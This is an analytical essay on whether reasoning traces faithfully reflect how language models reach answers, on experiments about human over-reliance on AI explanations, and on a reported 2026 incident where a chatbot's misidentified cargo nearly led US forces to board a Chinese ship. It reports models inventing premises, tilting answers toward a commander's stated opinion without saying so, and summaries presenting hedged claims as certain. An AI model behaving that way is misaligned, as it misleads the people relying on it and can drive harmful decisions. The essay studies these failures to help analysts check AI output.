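Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, applied the method to fabrication. They wrote questions about published internet protocol specifications, a limited subject in which they could check every claim. They took reasoning traces that had ended in an invented answer, inserted a correction at one of three points, and let the model finish.

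The model accepted 71.83 percent of the edits, but only 22.5 percent of cases ended with the invented answer reversed. Yu and colleagues warn that the two figures use different totals, so dividing one by the other does not give the chance that an accepted correction works. Still, the results show that the model can accept a correction without reaching a corrected answer. In one example, it accepted the correction and dropped a false claim, but kept other errors and still answered wrongly. In others, it rejected the correction and added new false claims.

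Corrections had more effect near the start of a trace than near the end, perhaps because fewer steps already relied on the error. Lu and colleagues also inserted false statements into traces that had led to correct answers. Sometimes the false statement carried through to the answer, and sometimes the model dropped it and gave nearly the same answer as before.

An analyst could see something similar in conversation. Suppose a model concludes that an enemy brigade can advance because it received fuel on Tuesday, and the analyst replies that the delivery never arrived. The model might acknowledge the correction and still repeat its conclusion. Lu and colleagues edited the model's trace rather than correcting it in conversation, so their percentages don't apply directly. But the analyst should check whether the conclusion has changed and, if it hasn't, find out what now supports it.

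A model can keep its answer after researchers edit a step it really relied on, because its other reasons may be enough to support that answer. If the brigade also holds a large fuel reserve, the missed delivery may not matter, and the model would be right to keep its conclusion. Researchers also insert text that the model might never have written, and the model may treat that text differently from its own.

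Even so, other evidence suggests that the words in a trace can matter less than they appear to. Hu and colleagues describe work by Valmeekam and colleagues on artificial problems. Models in that work reached correct answers after invalid or irrelevant reasoning, and training on corrupted traces did little harm. In an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, a repeated filler phrase also raised accuracy.

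### Three failures in one intelligence judgment

The displayed reasoning can contradict the answer, support it with reasons that did not produce it, or give the real reasons when one of them is false. These failures look different to a reader, as a hypothetical judgment shows.

A staff has reports on a brigade across a river. According to one report, the brigade has moved its artillery forward, but another places its bridging equipment 90 kilometres to the rear. The staff asks a model how likely an attack is in the next 72 hours and adds that the commander is already convinced one is coming. The model answers that an attack is likely.

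**The trace contradicts the answer.** The trace ends with the conclusion that an attack is unlikely because the bridging equipment is too far back, but the answer in the brief is "likely". An analyst who reads both can see that something is wrong without opening the packet.

Contradictions of this kind seem to account for few errors. Yao and colleagues used a language model to check for them in wrong answers that three open reasoning models gave to factual questions. It found them in 1.0 to 4.6 percent of those answers, most often for the model trained only by reinforcement learning.

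When a model's reasoning trace contradicts its answer, the contradiction doesn't show which is right. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a model was asked which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers. Its trace settled on Freddie Keppard, with some doubt, but its answer was Fred Hager. The paper lists Keppard as correct, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's, so a reader who noticed the mismatch and chose the name in the trace would still have been wrong.

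**The reasons in the trace did not produce the answer.** The trace now includes the artillery movement and the point that trucks could bring up the bridging equipment in a day, and it ends with the conclusion that an attack is likely. The facts are genuine and the argument is reasonable, but the sentence about the commander's conviction, which the trace omits, tipped the model towards "likely".

The analyst can't tell from the output whether the sentence about the commander influenced the answer, and checking the citations won't help because they are all correct. The staff would have to run its own planted-cue experiment by deleting that sentence and asking again several times. If the answer usually drops to "unlikely", the model was partly repeating the commander's opinion. The reasons in the trace might still justify the original judgment, but the staff would have to assess them as it would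 a new argument.

**A faithful trace can contain a fabricated premise.** Suppose the trace includes the claim that the brigade received fuel on Tuesday, adds the artillery movement and concludes that an attack is likely, but no report mentions a fuel delivery. If a researcher deletes the fuel step and the model's answer changes to "unlikely", the trace passes the editing test as faithful, because the answer depended on the fabricated step.

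An analyst can't see this from the displayed reasoning alone either, but can find it by checking each premise against the packet, where no report supports the premise about fuel. The invented edges that Heyman and Zylberberg found in graph problems appear to have worked in the same way.

| Failure | Reading the trace and the answer | Checking the packet | Asking again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace contradicts the answer | Reveals it | Shows which conclusion has better support | May give a consistent brief, but doesn't settle which conclusion is right |
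| Reasons did not produce the answer | Does not reveal it | Does not reveal it if the cited facts are genuine | Can reveal it if the staff removes the suspected influence |
| Faithful trace with a false premise | Does not reveal it | Reveals it, because no report supports the premise | May reveal it, unless the model invents the same premise again |

Faithfulness research concentrates on the middle row (whether the trace shows the real basis for the answer), but the bottom row (whether the premises are true) matters most for fabrication. A perfectly faithful trace could still contain the invented fuel delivery. Faithfulness would help the analyst, though, because checking the premises in the trace would then mean checking the real basis for the judgment.

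People also agree more readily about contradictions than about invented premises. Two members of Yu and colleagues' laboratory separately examined 48 full traces. They agreed in every case on whether the answer contradicted the trace, and found four contradictions. Their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) on whether a step contained an unsupported premise was 0.65. They labelled traces from existing tests at their own pace, so officers working against a deadline might agree less.

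A correction in the displayed reasoning can also falsely reassure the reader. In another part of their study, Lu and colleagues put about three false statements into each technical question. Of 863 questions, 484 met their criteria for a consistently invented answer and only 92 met those for consistent rejection of the errors. In the traces for the invented answers, the model corrected or rejected about three quarters of the planted errors, but it also added an average of 5.25 false claims of its own. The average was 0.73 in the traces for questions that had no planted errors and that the model answered correctly.

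The researchers think the model sometimes recognised an error and then invented further facts that fitted the question's false premise. An analyst who watched a model reject a doubtful report about the brigade might become less careful just when the model starts adding claims of its own.

### When the task needs written steps

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025) that the cues in the planted-cue studies are too easy to use. A model can copy a suggested option without any working, so it may have nothing to write down. When METR planted cues that a model could use only by working through them, the traces nearly always showed that work.

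Research on misbehaviour supports the same distinction. Hu and colleagues report that a model's trace often reveals its plan when cheating on a task takes several steps, but that models frequently take simple shortcuts without mentioning them.

This is a good argument for reading traces in some staff work. To calculate when 120 vehicles will clear a bridge, a model probably needs to write down the distance, the speed and the crossing rate, so an analyst can expect to find those figures in a full trace and check each one. When judging whether a brigade will attack, however, the model could adopt the commander's view in a single step and then write a page of reasons.

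A trace can help indicate whether an answer is reliable even when it explains the answer poorly. In Lu and colleagues' data, traces that led to invented answers on sound questions contained about 37 hedging words such as "perhaps", compared with 17 in traces that led to correct answers. Part of the difference arose because the traces with invented answers were longer, but they also contained about 50% more hedges per claim (0.71 against 0.46). An analyst could treat frequent hedging in the trace as a reason to check a brief sooner, particularly if the final answer expresses no doubt. A trace without hedging wouldn't show that the brief is accurate, because a model may state an invented fact confidently from the start.

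METR's argument depends on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that changes as models improve. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), reports that the model writes shorter reasoning and seems to need written reasoning less, which leaves less to monitor. A newer model may be able to solve a time-and-distance problem without writing out the working that an older model needed.

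Even where the argument holds, it concerns only how the model reached its answer. In the convoy example, the arrival time did come from the written calculation, but the model had invented the crossing rate it used.

### When the user sees only a summary

Most of these experiments use full traces, but users of commercial models often see only a summary or nothing. The summary is also generated text, so it can misstate the trace, which can itself misstate what produced the answer.

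Sometimes no summary of the reasoning appears. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The provider never showed the full reasoning, and the summary was empty in 50, 20 or 7 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. The models had still used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens, which the provider charged for, so an empty summary doesn't mean that a model answered without reasoning.

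The gap also limits what researchers can learn about fabrication. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's references were more verifiable when it reasoned longer. This is evidence that longer reasoning can reduce one kind of fabrication, which is relevant to products that must cite their sources.

To see how the reasoning had changed, the researchers had GPT-5.5 score the summaries for signs of care, such as checking that a publication exists or that its authors and title are right. But 138 low-effort and 101 high-effort responses had no summary. The researchers gave these the lowest score and cautioned that it means only that no such check was visible. Any explanation of why the references improved depends on the summaries, although the evidence that they improved does not.

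A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out important uncertainty. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that summaries for Claude models contained about a fifth of the underlying reasoning, and that one summary presented a hedged recollection as a definite value. In an intelligence brief, that change would turn "the brigade may have received fuel" into "the brigade received fuel", and the analyst would have no warning that the claim was uncertain.

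Yu and colleagues use an arithmetic problem to show what readers can and cannot check without a model's full reasoning trace. The model has to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It takes the remainder of 1024 as 29 instead of 1, makes three similar mistakes, and answers 27. Readers can see where the calculation first went wrong in the full trace, but not in the answer alone or in a summary that mentions only modular arithmetic and the result of 27. With any of the three versions, they can still redo the calculation from the question and get the correct answer, 3.

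The same applies to the judgment about the brigade. If the summary reads only that the model "weighed artillery movements and logistics", the analyst can't see the invented fuel delivery. A summary that gives only the final conclusion may also hide a contradiction between the full trace and the answer. The analyst can still test the brief against the packet, but can no longer see which premise to test first. A list of inputs with their supporting passages, as in the convoy problem, would partly solve this. The model may still leave out a premise it used, but the analyst can judge whether the listed ones are enough to support the conclusion.

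## Experiments on how people judge answers that come with reasons

Reading a model's reasons, in full or in summary, could make an analyst more likely to believe a false answer, or it could give the analyst something to check. Either could happen whether or not the reasons reflect how the model reached its answer, because readers respond to the text they see.

To tell these effects apart, an experiment has to measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Researchers call accepting wrong answers over-reliance. Suppose officers who see only a model's answers accept 60 percent of the right ones and 50 percent of the wrong ones. If adding reasons raises these figures to 75 and 65 percent, the officers accept more answers but are no better at telling right from wrong, since the gap is still 10 points. If the figures become 75 and 40 percent, the reasons have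 helped them tell the difference.

### Longer explanations and higher confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. The questions were trivia and multiple-choice exam questions, mostly on subjects the participants knew little about. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. These are old models that answer directly, and each chose its answer before writing the explanation.

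Readers tended to overestimate how often the models were right, and they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, a reader was more confident in the right answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time, so the explanations left readers without much of the information in those probabilities.

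In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the responses. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers' confidence rose with each increase in length, but their ability to pick out the right answers did not improve (54 percent for long explanations and 57 percent for the briefest responses). A commander who receives a longer justification from a model may likewise become more confident without being better able to tell whether the answer is right.

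The stated level of certainty also strongly affected readers' confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, readers' confidence followed accuracy more closely. Readers could then recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it, so their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. An analyst with the same problem could at least ask for more intelligence to be collected.

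More detail can have a similar effect even when it isn't an explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of displaying AI advice that was right 75 percent of the time. Between the first display and the richest, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 68 to 77 percent, and the share of wrong advice they followed rose from 56 to 65 percent, so the gap hardly changed. Because most of the advice was right, people still made better decisions overall, accepting about seven more right recommendations and two more wrong ones in every 100 decisions. The richer display is therefore better only if accepting a wrong recommendation does less than about three and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That condition may hold for a lead to follow up but is unlikely to for a target.

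### Readers shown the traces of a reasoning model

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the traces themselves. People judged whether DeepSeek-R1 had correctly answered mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each saw eight problems, half of them with wrong answers, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

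Each of five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either R1's full trace, a summary of that trace, an explanation written afterwards by another model to support the answer, or that other model's arguments for and against the answer. The last column of the table is the difference between the two columns before it.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
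|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

People accepted 54 percent of wrong answers with or without a trace, but accepted 15 points more of the right answers when they saw a trace. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that traces, like one-sided explanations, make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. "False trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 42 percent with a trace and 47 percent without one, although the paper claims that traces increased it.

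The results also don't establish that traces help. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so chance could produce a difference of 13 or 14 points, or more because each person made several of the judgments. The 15-point rise is at the edge of that range. When people saw arguments on both sides, the share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 7 points, which is well within the range, although Palod and colleagues present these two-sided explanations as the only kind that truly improved judgment.

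A clearer danger is that readers relied heavily on their sense of having followed the model's reasoning, which was only a slight sign that the answer was right. When readers said that a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent when they said it hadn't. Yet the published rates imply that 45 percent of the answers with "helpful" traces were wrong, compared with 56 percent of the others.

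Readers also rated the one-sided explanation as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, compared with 57 percent for the actual trace, although the explanation came from a model that had not produced the answer. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), also from Kambhampati's group, readers found R1's raw traces harder to follow and more tiring than summaries, explanations written afterward, or correct traces generated by an algorithm. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) appears to report the same ratings, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

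An untidy trace may still help readers spot invented answers. Lu and colleagues found more hedging in traces that led to such answers, and a reader who sees a model change its answer several times has a reason to doubt the result. A polished explanation may remove that signal. This could be why the full trace gave a wider gap than its summary, but with so few participants the difference may be due to chance.

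### Which errors readers notice

Detecting a wrong answer is different from detecting a flaw in the reasons. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied flaws in the reasons. Each of 800 participants read one moral judgment about a picture and a short text, together with a model's chain of reasoning. Some chains were sound, and in the rest the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

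Readers reported an error in 69 percent of the reasoning chains with a contradiction and 66 percent of those with an invented detail, but only 39 percent of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 16 percent of the sound chains, so some of their correct reports were probably lucky false alarms. Readers therefore missed about one in three invented details, even though they could see the picture and text and had to say whether the reasoning contained an error. A staff officer may be more careful than a paid online participant, but has to check the reasoning against a packet of documents, usually without being told that it may contain an error.

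The result for omissions is also worrying because omission was the most common failure in the MA-Bench briefs.

Confident wording such as "it is evident that" made readers less likely to report errors than neutral wording did. The estimated effect would lower a detection rate of 66 percent to about 54 percent. Readers agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much with either wording. Park and colleagues also found that readers who agreed with a verdict were somewhat less likely to report a flaw in the reasoning behind it. Agreement may have made them less critical, or noticing a flaw may have made them disagree. If agreement made them less critical, a commander who already expects an attack is a poor choice to check a model's reasons for predicting one.

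The layout of reasons also affects how people judge them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning that GPT-5 had written on request in six formats. The researchers planted one error in some of the material, either a false premise or a wrong calculation. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. With the preferred formats, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness to check. Military staffs like structured products, so they may trust a model's neat list of sub-problems more than they should.

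### When reasons make an answer cheaper to check

Some experiments have found that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, so over-reliance is partly a choice to save effort. When a task was harder to do alone, people used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Over-reliance increased when the explanations were harder to understand and decreased when correct work earned a larger bonus.

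The condition can be written as a formula. Let *q* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *d* the chance that checking the reasons would reveal the error. Let *c*<sub>check</sub> be the cost of checking the reasons and *c*<sub>redo</sub> the cost of doing the task again, and assume that doing it again reveals any error. Checking the reasons is the best choice if

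$$q\,d\,L - c_{\text{check}} > \max\left(0,\; qL - c_{\text{redo}}\right)$$

The left side is the net benefit of checking the reasons. The right side is the net benefit of the better alternative, either accepting the answer unchecked (0) or redoing the work. An explanation can therefore fail to help because checking it takes too long or because checking it would not reveal the error.

Suppose a staff asks a model when a supply column will arrive, and the model lists the distance and speed for each of five legs, with the map or document that supplies each figure. If there is a 10 percent chance that the answer is wrong and a wrong arrival time would waste 600 minutes of work, the expected loss is 60 minutes. Planning the route again would take 90 minutes, so an officer who sees only the arrival time would do better to accept it unchecked. But comparing the listed figures with their sources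 and recalculating the total would take only 10 minutes and reveal nine errors in ten. The net benefit is 0.9 × 60 − 10, or 44 minutes, so an officer who has the figures should check them.

This depends on the sources being listed because, as in the convoy example, repeating the arithmetic would not reveal an invented figure.

Now suppose the staff asks whether a brigade intends to attack. The model answers, without citing anything, that an attack is likely because the brigade has massed its artillery, its commander favours bold action and its government needs a victory. To check those reasons, an analyst must search the whole packet for each one, which might take 80 minutes in all, nearly as long as the 90 needed to write a new assessment. Even if all three are true, no calculation leads from them to "likely", so the check might reveal only half of the errors. With the same chance of error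 and the same loss as before, the check's net benefit is 0.5 × 60 − 80, or −50 minutes. An analyst who is short of time will probably just read the reasons, which can raise confidence without checking anything.

If the model cited a passage for each reason and the check then took 20 minutes, checking would have a net benefit of 10 minutes. If the stakes were much higher, with a loss of 2,400 minutes, it would be better to redo the work, because an independent assessment would be worth 150 minutes and checking the cited reasons would be worth 100. Citations make the premises quicker to verify but don't test the inference, so for a serious decision somebody should make that inference separately.

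No experiment has tested these two products, but other findings fit the analysis. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Citations and inconsistencies within wrong explanations were both associated with less over-reliance. Readers can notice such inconsistencies with almost no effort.

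General warnings are less effective. The same paper describes a test in which 400 people received AI advice while answering logic questions and estimating quantities from images. A permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer each reduced over-reliance in some settings. But they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after a poor decision. A notice on a headquarters chatbot that its output may be wrong could likewise make officers discount sound answers along with false ones.

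People who have evidence to check can still be confident in a wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si and colleagues gave people retrieved documents, model explanations or both to help them judge claims. Average confidence in wrong judgments was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People given only explanations were less confident than those given retrieved documents, both when they were wrong and when they were right.

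### Experiments with national-security tasks

The largest experiment with a military task tested advice given without reasons. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each of ten aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong and was said to come from an AI or a human analyst. They could then change their answer.

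The probability that people switched their answers after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 percent for those with the least, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. However, switching includes changes to the right answer, so these figures measure readiness to follow advice, which is only sometimes a mistake.

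Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and counted the mistakes separately. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the main comparison, which covers cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer about the easier aircraft, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the cadets' greater accuracy during practice.

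Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of cases, far more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets ignored correct AI advice eleven times as often as they followed mistaken advice. They were also nearly twice as likely to switch when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right.

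Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. Timing may also have contributed, since the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Cadets are also students, not experienced officers. People can check in seconds whether an aircraft matches a picture, so the task is more like the route calculation than the assessment of intent.

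*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a smaller study, tested whether 32 serving intelligence analysts could tell real images from AI-generated ones, and found that training helped. It did not test how analysts respond to an AI's reasons.

No published study appears to have tested which answers serving officers, planning staffs or intelligence analysts accept when they are shown reasoning traces. So nobody knows whether military training protects readers against a persuasive trace, as it may have protected the cadets against advice given without reasons.

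One civilian study gives some reason for caution. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), professional tutors and members of the public made teaching decisions with an AI's advice. When the AI was wrong and gave only its recommendation, the tutors erred 66 percent of the time and the public 76 percent. When the AI added written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The tutors did better again when the AI also highlighted parts of the material, perhaps because the highlighting showed them where to look. The equivalent for a staff would be a brief that marks the passage in the packet that supports each claim.

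## A reported case: the false intelligence report on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, US forces nearly acted on a false intelligence report. A brief that marked the passage behind each claim might have stopped it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the case for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed sources.

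### What CNN's sources described

During the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four of CNN's sources said that the military planned to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of them and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that a special operations command analyst had used AI to produce it and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

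One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Some retellings, including TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, attribute these remarks to different people, which makes the judgment look better supported than it is.

Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* repeats CNN's account. The analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence reporting from Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, on the ship's manifest (its declared cargo list). The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and reached its false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

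Press accounts differ on how the signals intelligence reached the chatbot. Hindustan Times describes the chatbot as drawing on material held by the government, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that the analyst fed the material in. If the chatbot searched secret databases itself, it selected the evidence, and the analyst may never have seen the originals. An analyst who pasted the material in had the originals and could have checked the answer against them.

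### Official responses

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. In a later statement for The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Defense Department official neither confirmed nor denied the episode, declining to discuss specific intelligence reports and affirming the department's commitment to "rigorous verification".

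Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. They also wanted access to any similar cases that had not become public, according to Report.az's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026). Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that the senators cited a "public report" of the incident and called it a "potential AI-hallucination", so their letter does not corroborate CNN's account. A letter from two members of the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, does not corroborate it either. It mentioned the ship in asking the White House for a briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

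No inspector general appears to have published any findings. The public evidence is still one news organisation's account from four anonymous people.

### Which requirement would have caught the error

Several rules on sources and uncertainty in Directives 203 and 206 are relevant to this episode. Directive 206 covers only designated types of product, so it is unclear whether it formally bound this report. Even so, its rules describe checks that the analyst or a reader could have made.

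The analyst started from reporting on a manifest, which records only what somebody declared. The declaration may be careless or deliberately false, so under Directive 203 the analyst should describe how far to trust it. To do this properly, the analyst would have to state what the manifest listed. That would not have established what was in the hold, but readers could have compared the declared cargo with the alleged nuclear components, and any mismatch would have needed an explanation.

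The chatbot's identification came next, and CNN's description of it as inaccurate could cover several different faults. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Possible fault | Example | Would following an endnote to its source expose it? | Requirement that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | The chatbot cites an intercepted message about uranium centrifuges, and no such message exists | Yes, because a reader could not retrieve the message | Precise citation |
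| Misread document | The manifest lists centrifugal pumps, which are ordinary industrial equipment, and the chatbot reports centrifuge parts | Yes, if the reader opens the manifest | Precise citation |
| Invalid inference | The shipper once supplied a nuclear laboratory, and the chatbot concludes that this cargo is nuclear too | No, because the cited fact is genuine | Separating evidence from conclusions and weighing alternatives |
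| False source | Someone on an intercepted call lies about the cargo | No, because the call says what the chatbot reports | Describing the source's credibility |

In the last case, the model would have fabricated nothing. CNN's sources blame the chatbot, which makes that case less likely, but they don't say which of the other three occurred. So "hallucination" is only a reasonable guess about the ship report.

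The rules on uncertainty would also have applied here. To state a likelihood and a level of confidence, an analyst would have had to ask what the identification depended on. If it depended on a single chatbot response that nobody had compared with its sources, an honest report would have expressed low confidence, and a commander might have asked for more intelligence before sending a boarding party. It is not known whether the report stated a confidence level or, if it did, whether the analyst had done the work to support it.

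### How the format hid the claim's origin

The cargo was already misidentified when the analyst used AI again. Even if AI copied the claim perfectly this second time, it could have done harm by hiding from recipients that the claim came from a chatbot. An officer who reads an answer in a chat window knows that a chatbot wrote it and may ask for its source. The officers who received this report saw a document in the usual format and, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, treated it as regular intelligence.

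The second use could also have left out a qualification in the chatbot's answer, as one summary of a Claude model's reasoning left out a qualification in that reasoning. Nobody has published the answer or the report, so outsiders can't tell whether that happened here.

An endnote citing the chatbot would have revealed its role but would not have satisfied Directive 206, which calls for the most original source available. The analyst would have had to go back to the manifest and the intercepts. Trying to cite them would have tested the claim, unless the analyst copied the references from the chatbot without opening them.

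Automated formatting is attractive because it saves time. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described a tool for spot reports, which are short accounts of an event. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, it cut the reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Nothing connects that tool to the false report about the ship. But a writer who spends 20 minutes on a report has to reread some of the evidence, and a tool that does the writing can remove this check without anyone deciding to drop it. The Indian Express reports that some intelligence officials told CNN rapid adoption was pressing analysts to produce and share information faster.

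The report's readers could have applied the retrieval rule themselves by asking for its sources. According to TechRadar, it is not known what verification anyone carried out before the report reached the people planning the operation. Officials familiar with the military's AI systems said the military has no single standard for checking their output. Without one, each headquarters can assume that an earlier headquarters did the checking.

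The officials who finally looked closely found the fault. This suggests that someone could have found it sooner, though CNN's sources did not explain what prompted the second look or which evidence settled the matter. Because an error could have led to an armed clash with China, it would have been worth spending even several hours checking the cargo claim independently.

### Why the case says nothing about reasoning

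CNN could not establish which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product. No public account establishes whether it was a reasoning model, what effort setting it used, or whether it displayed a reasoning trace that the analyst read. The ship's cargo is also unknown.

The known facts fit several incompatible explanations. The chatbot may have answered without reasoning first, in which case a reasoning model might have compared the manifest entry with its conclusion and caught the conflict. Or the chatbot may have been a reasoning model that generated reasoning that led to the false answer, much as gpt-oss-20b invented a list of fellows to support a guess. If there was a reasoning trace, it may have shown the false step, and the analyst may not have read it or may have found it convincing. Each explanation leads to the same false report, so the episode isn't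 evidence for or against reasoning.

An investigator with access to the original question, documents and model version could test whether reasoning affects how often this error occurs. They could run the question 100 times with reasoning on and 100 times with it off, then count how often the nuclear claim appears in each set. If it appeared in 40 runs without reasoning and 10 with it, reasoning would have made this error less likely, although the result would not carry over to other questions. The necessary records may exist, since FedScoop reports that the National Archives tells agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on them for decisions.

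A former senior official told CNN that "the internal tools are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, test results for commercial models are a fair guide to the models inside government tools, but not to the databases and instructions the government adds.

### GenAI.mil and the other tools in use

The best-known candidate is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for chatbots and related tools. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it could be used to "conduct deep research" and "format documents". Those uses resemble the analyst's two steps, but almost any chatbot can do both. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it is unclear whether the analyst used the portal.

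The secret signals intelligence is a reason to doubt that the chatbot was a tool approved for unclassified work. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* on 31 August that the Pentagon had added an OpenAI product to its list of AI tools approved for such work. An analyst who put secret intercepts into a tool on that list would have broken security rules. A chatbot that could reach the intercepts by itself would more probably have run on a classified network. The OpenAI product is also unlikely to have been the chatbot involved because it was approved months after the incident.

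Other systems were available. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System during the war. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* mentions a reported agreement in February for military use of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company. None of this shows which tool was used, and an analyst could also have used an ordinary commercial chatbot.

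GenAI.mil matters here mainly for its scale. The department said that more than 1.3 million personnel had used it within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, figures that TechRadar repeats. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) put the number of users at 1.5 million in June, about half of the department's three million military and civilian staff. But the average user entered only roughly one to three prompts a week, if 1.3 million people entered between 20 and 90 million prompts over five months.

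It is harder to establish which model versions those users had and whether they could switch reasoning on. In commercial products, "deep research" normally means a function that searches many sources in several steps and writes up the results, usually using a reasoning model. So some GenAI.mil users have probably had access to reasoning. The number of prompts that used it is unknown, and without that figure nobody could compare error rates with and without reasoning, even if the Pentagon published its errors.

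### Other reported cases

There are few documented cases of invented content in military or intelligence products. According to The Indian Express, one of CNN's sources said that similar fabrications had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community since these tools became common. The remark, as reported, includes no product, date or consequence that anyone could check.

The senators' letter also discusses the American missile strike in late February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children. The senators cite reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the central failures were an analyst's note that others missed and computer systems that did not share information. Albergotti (2026) had earlier reported, in *Humans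 — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans.

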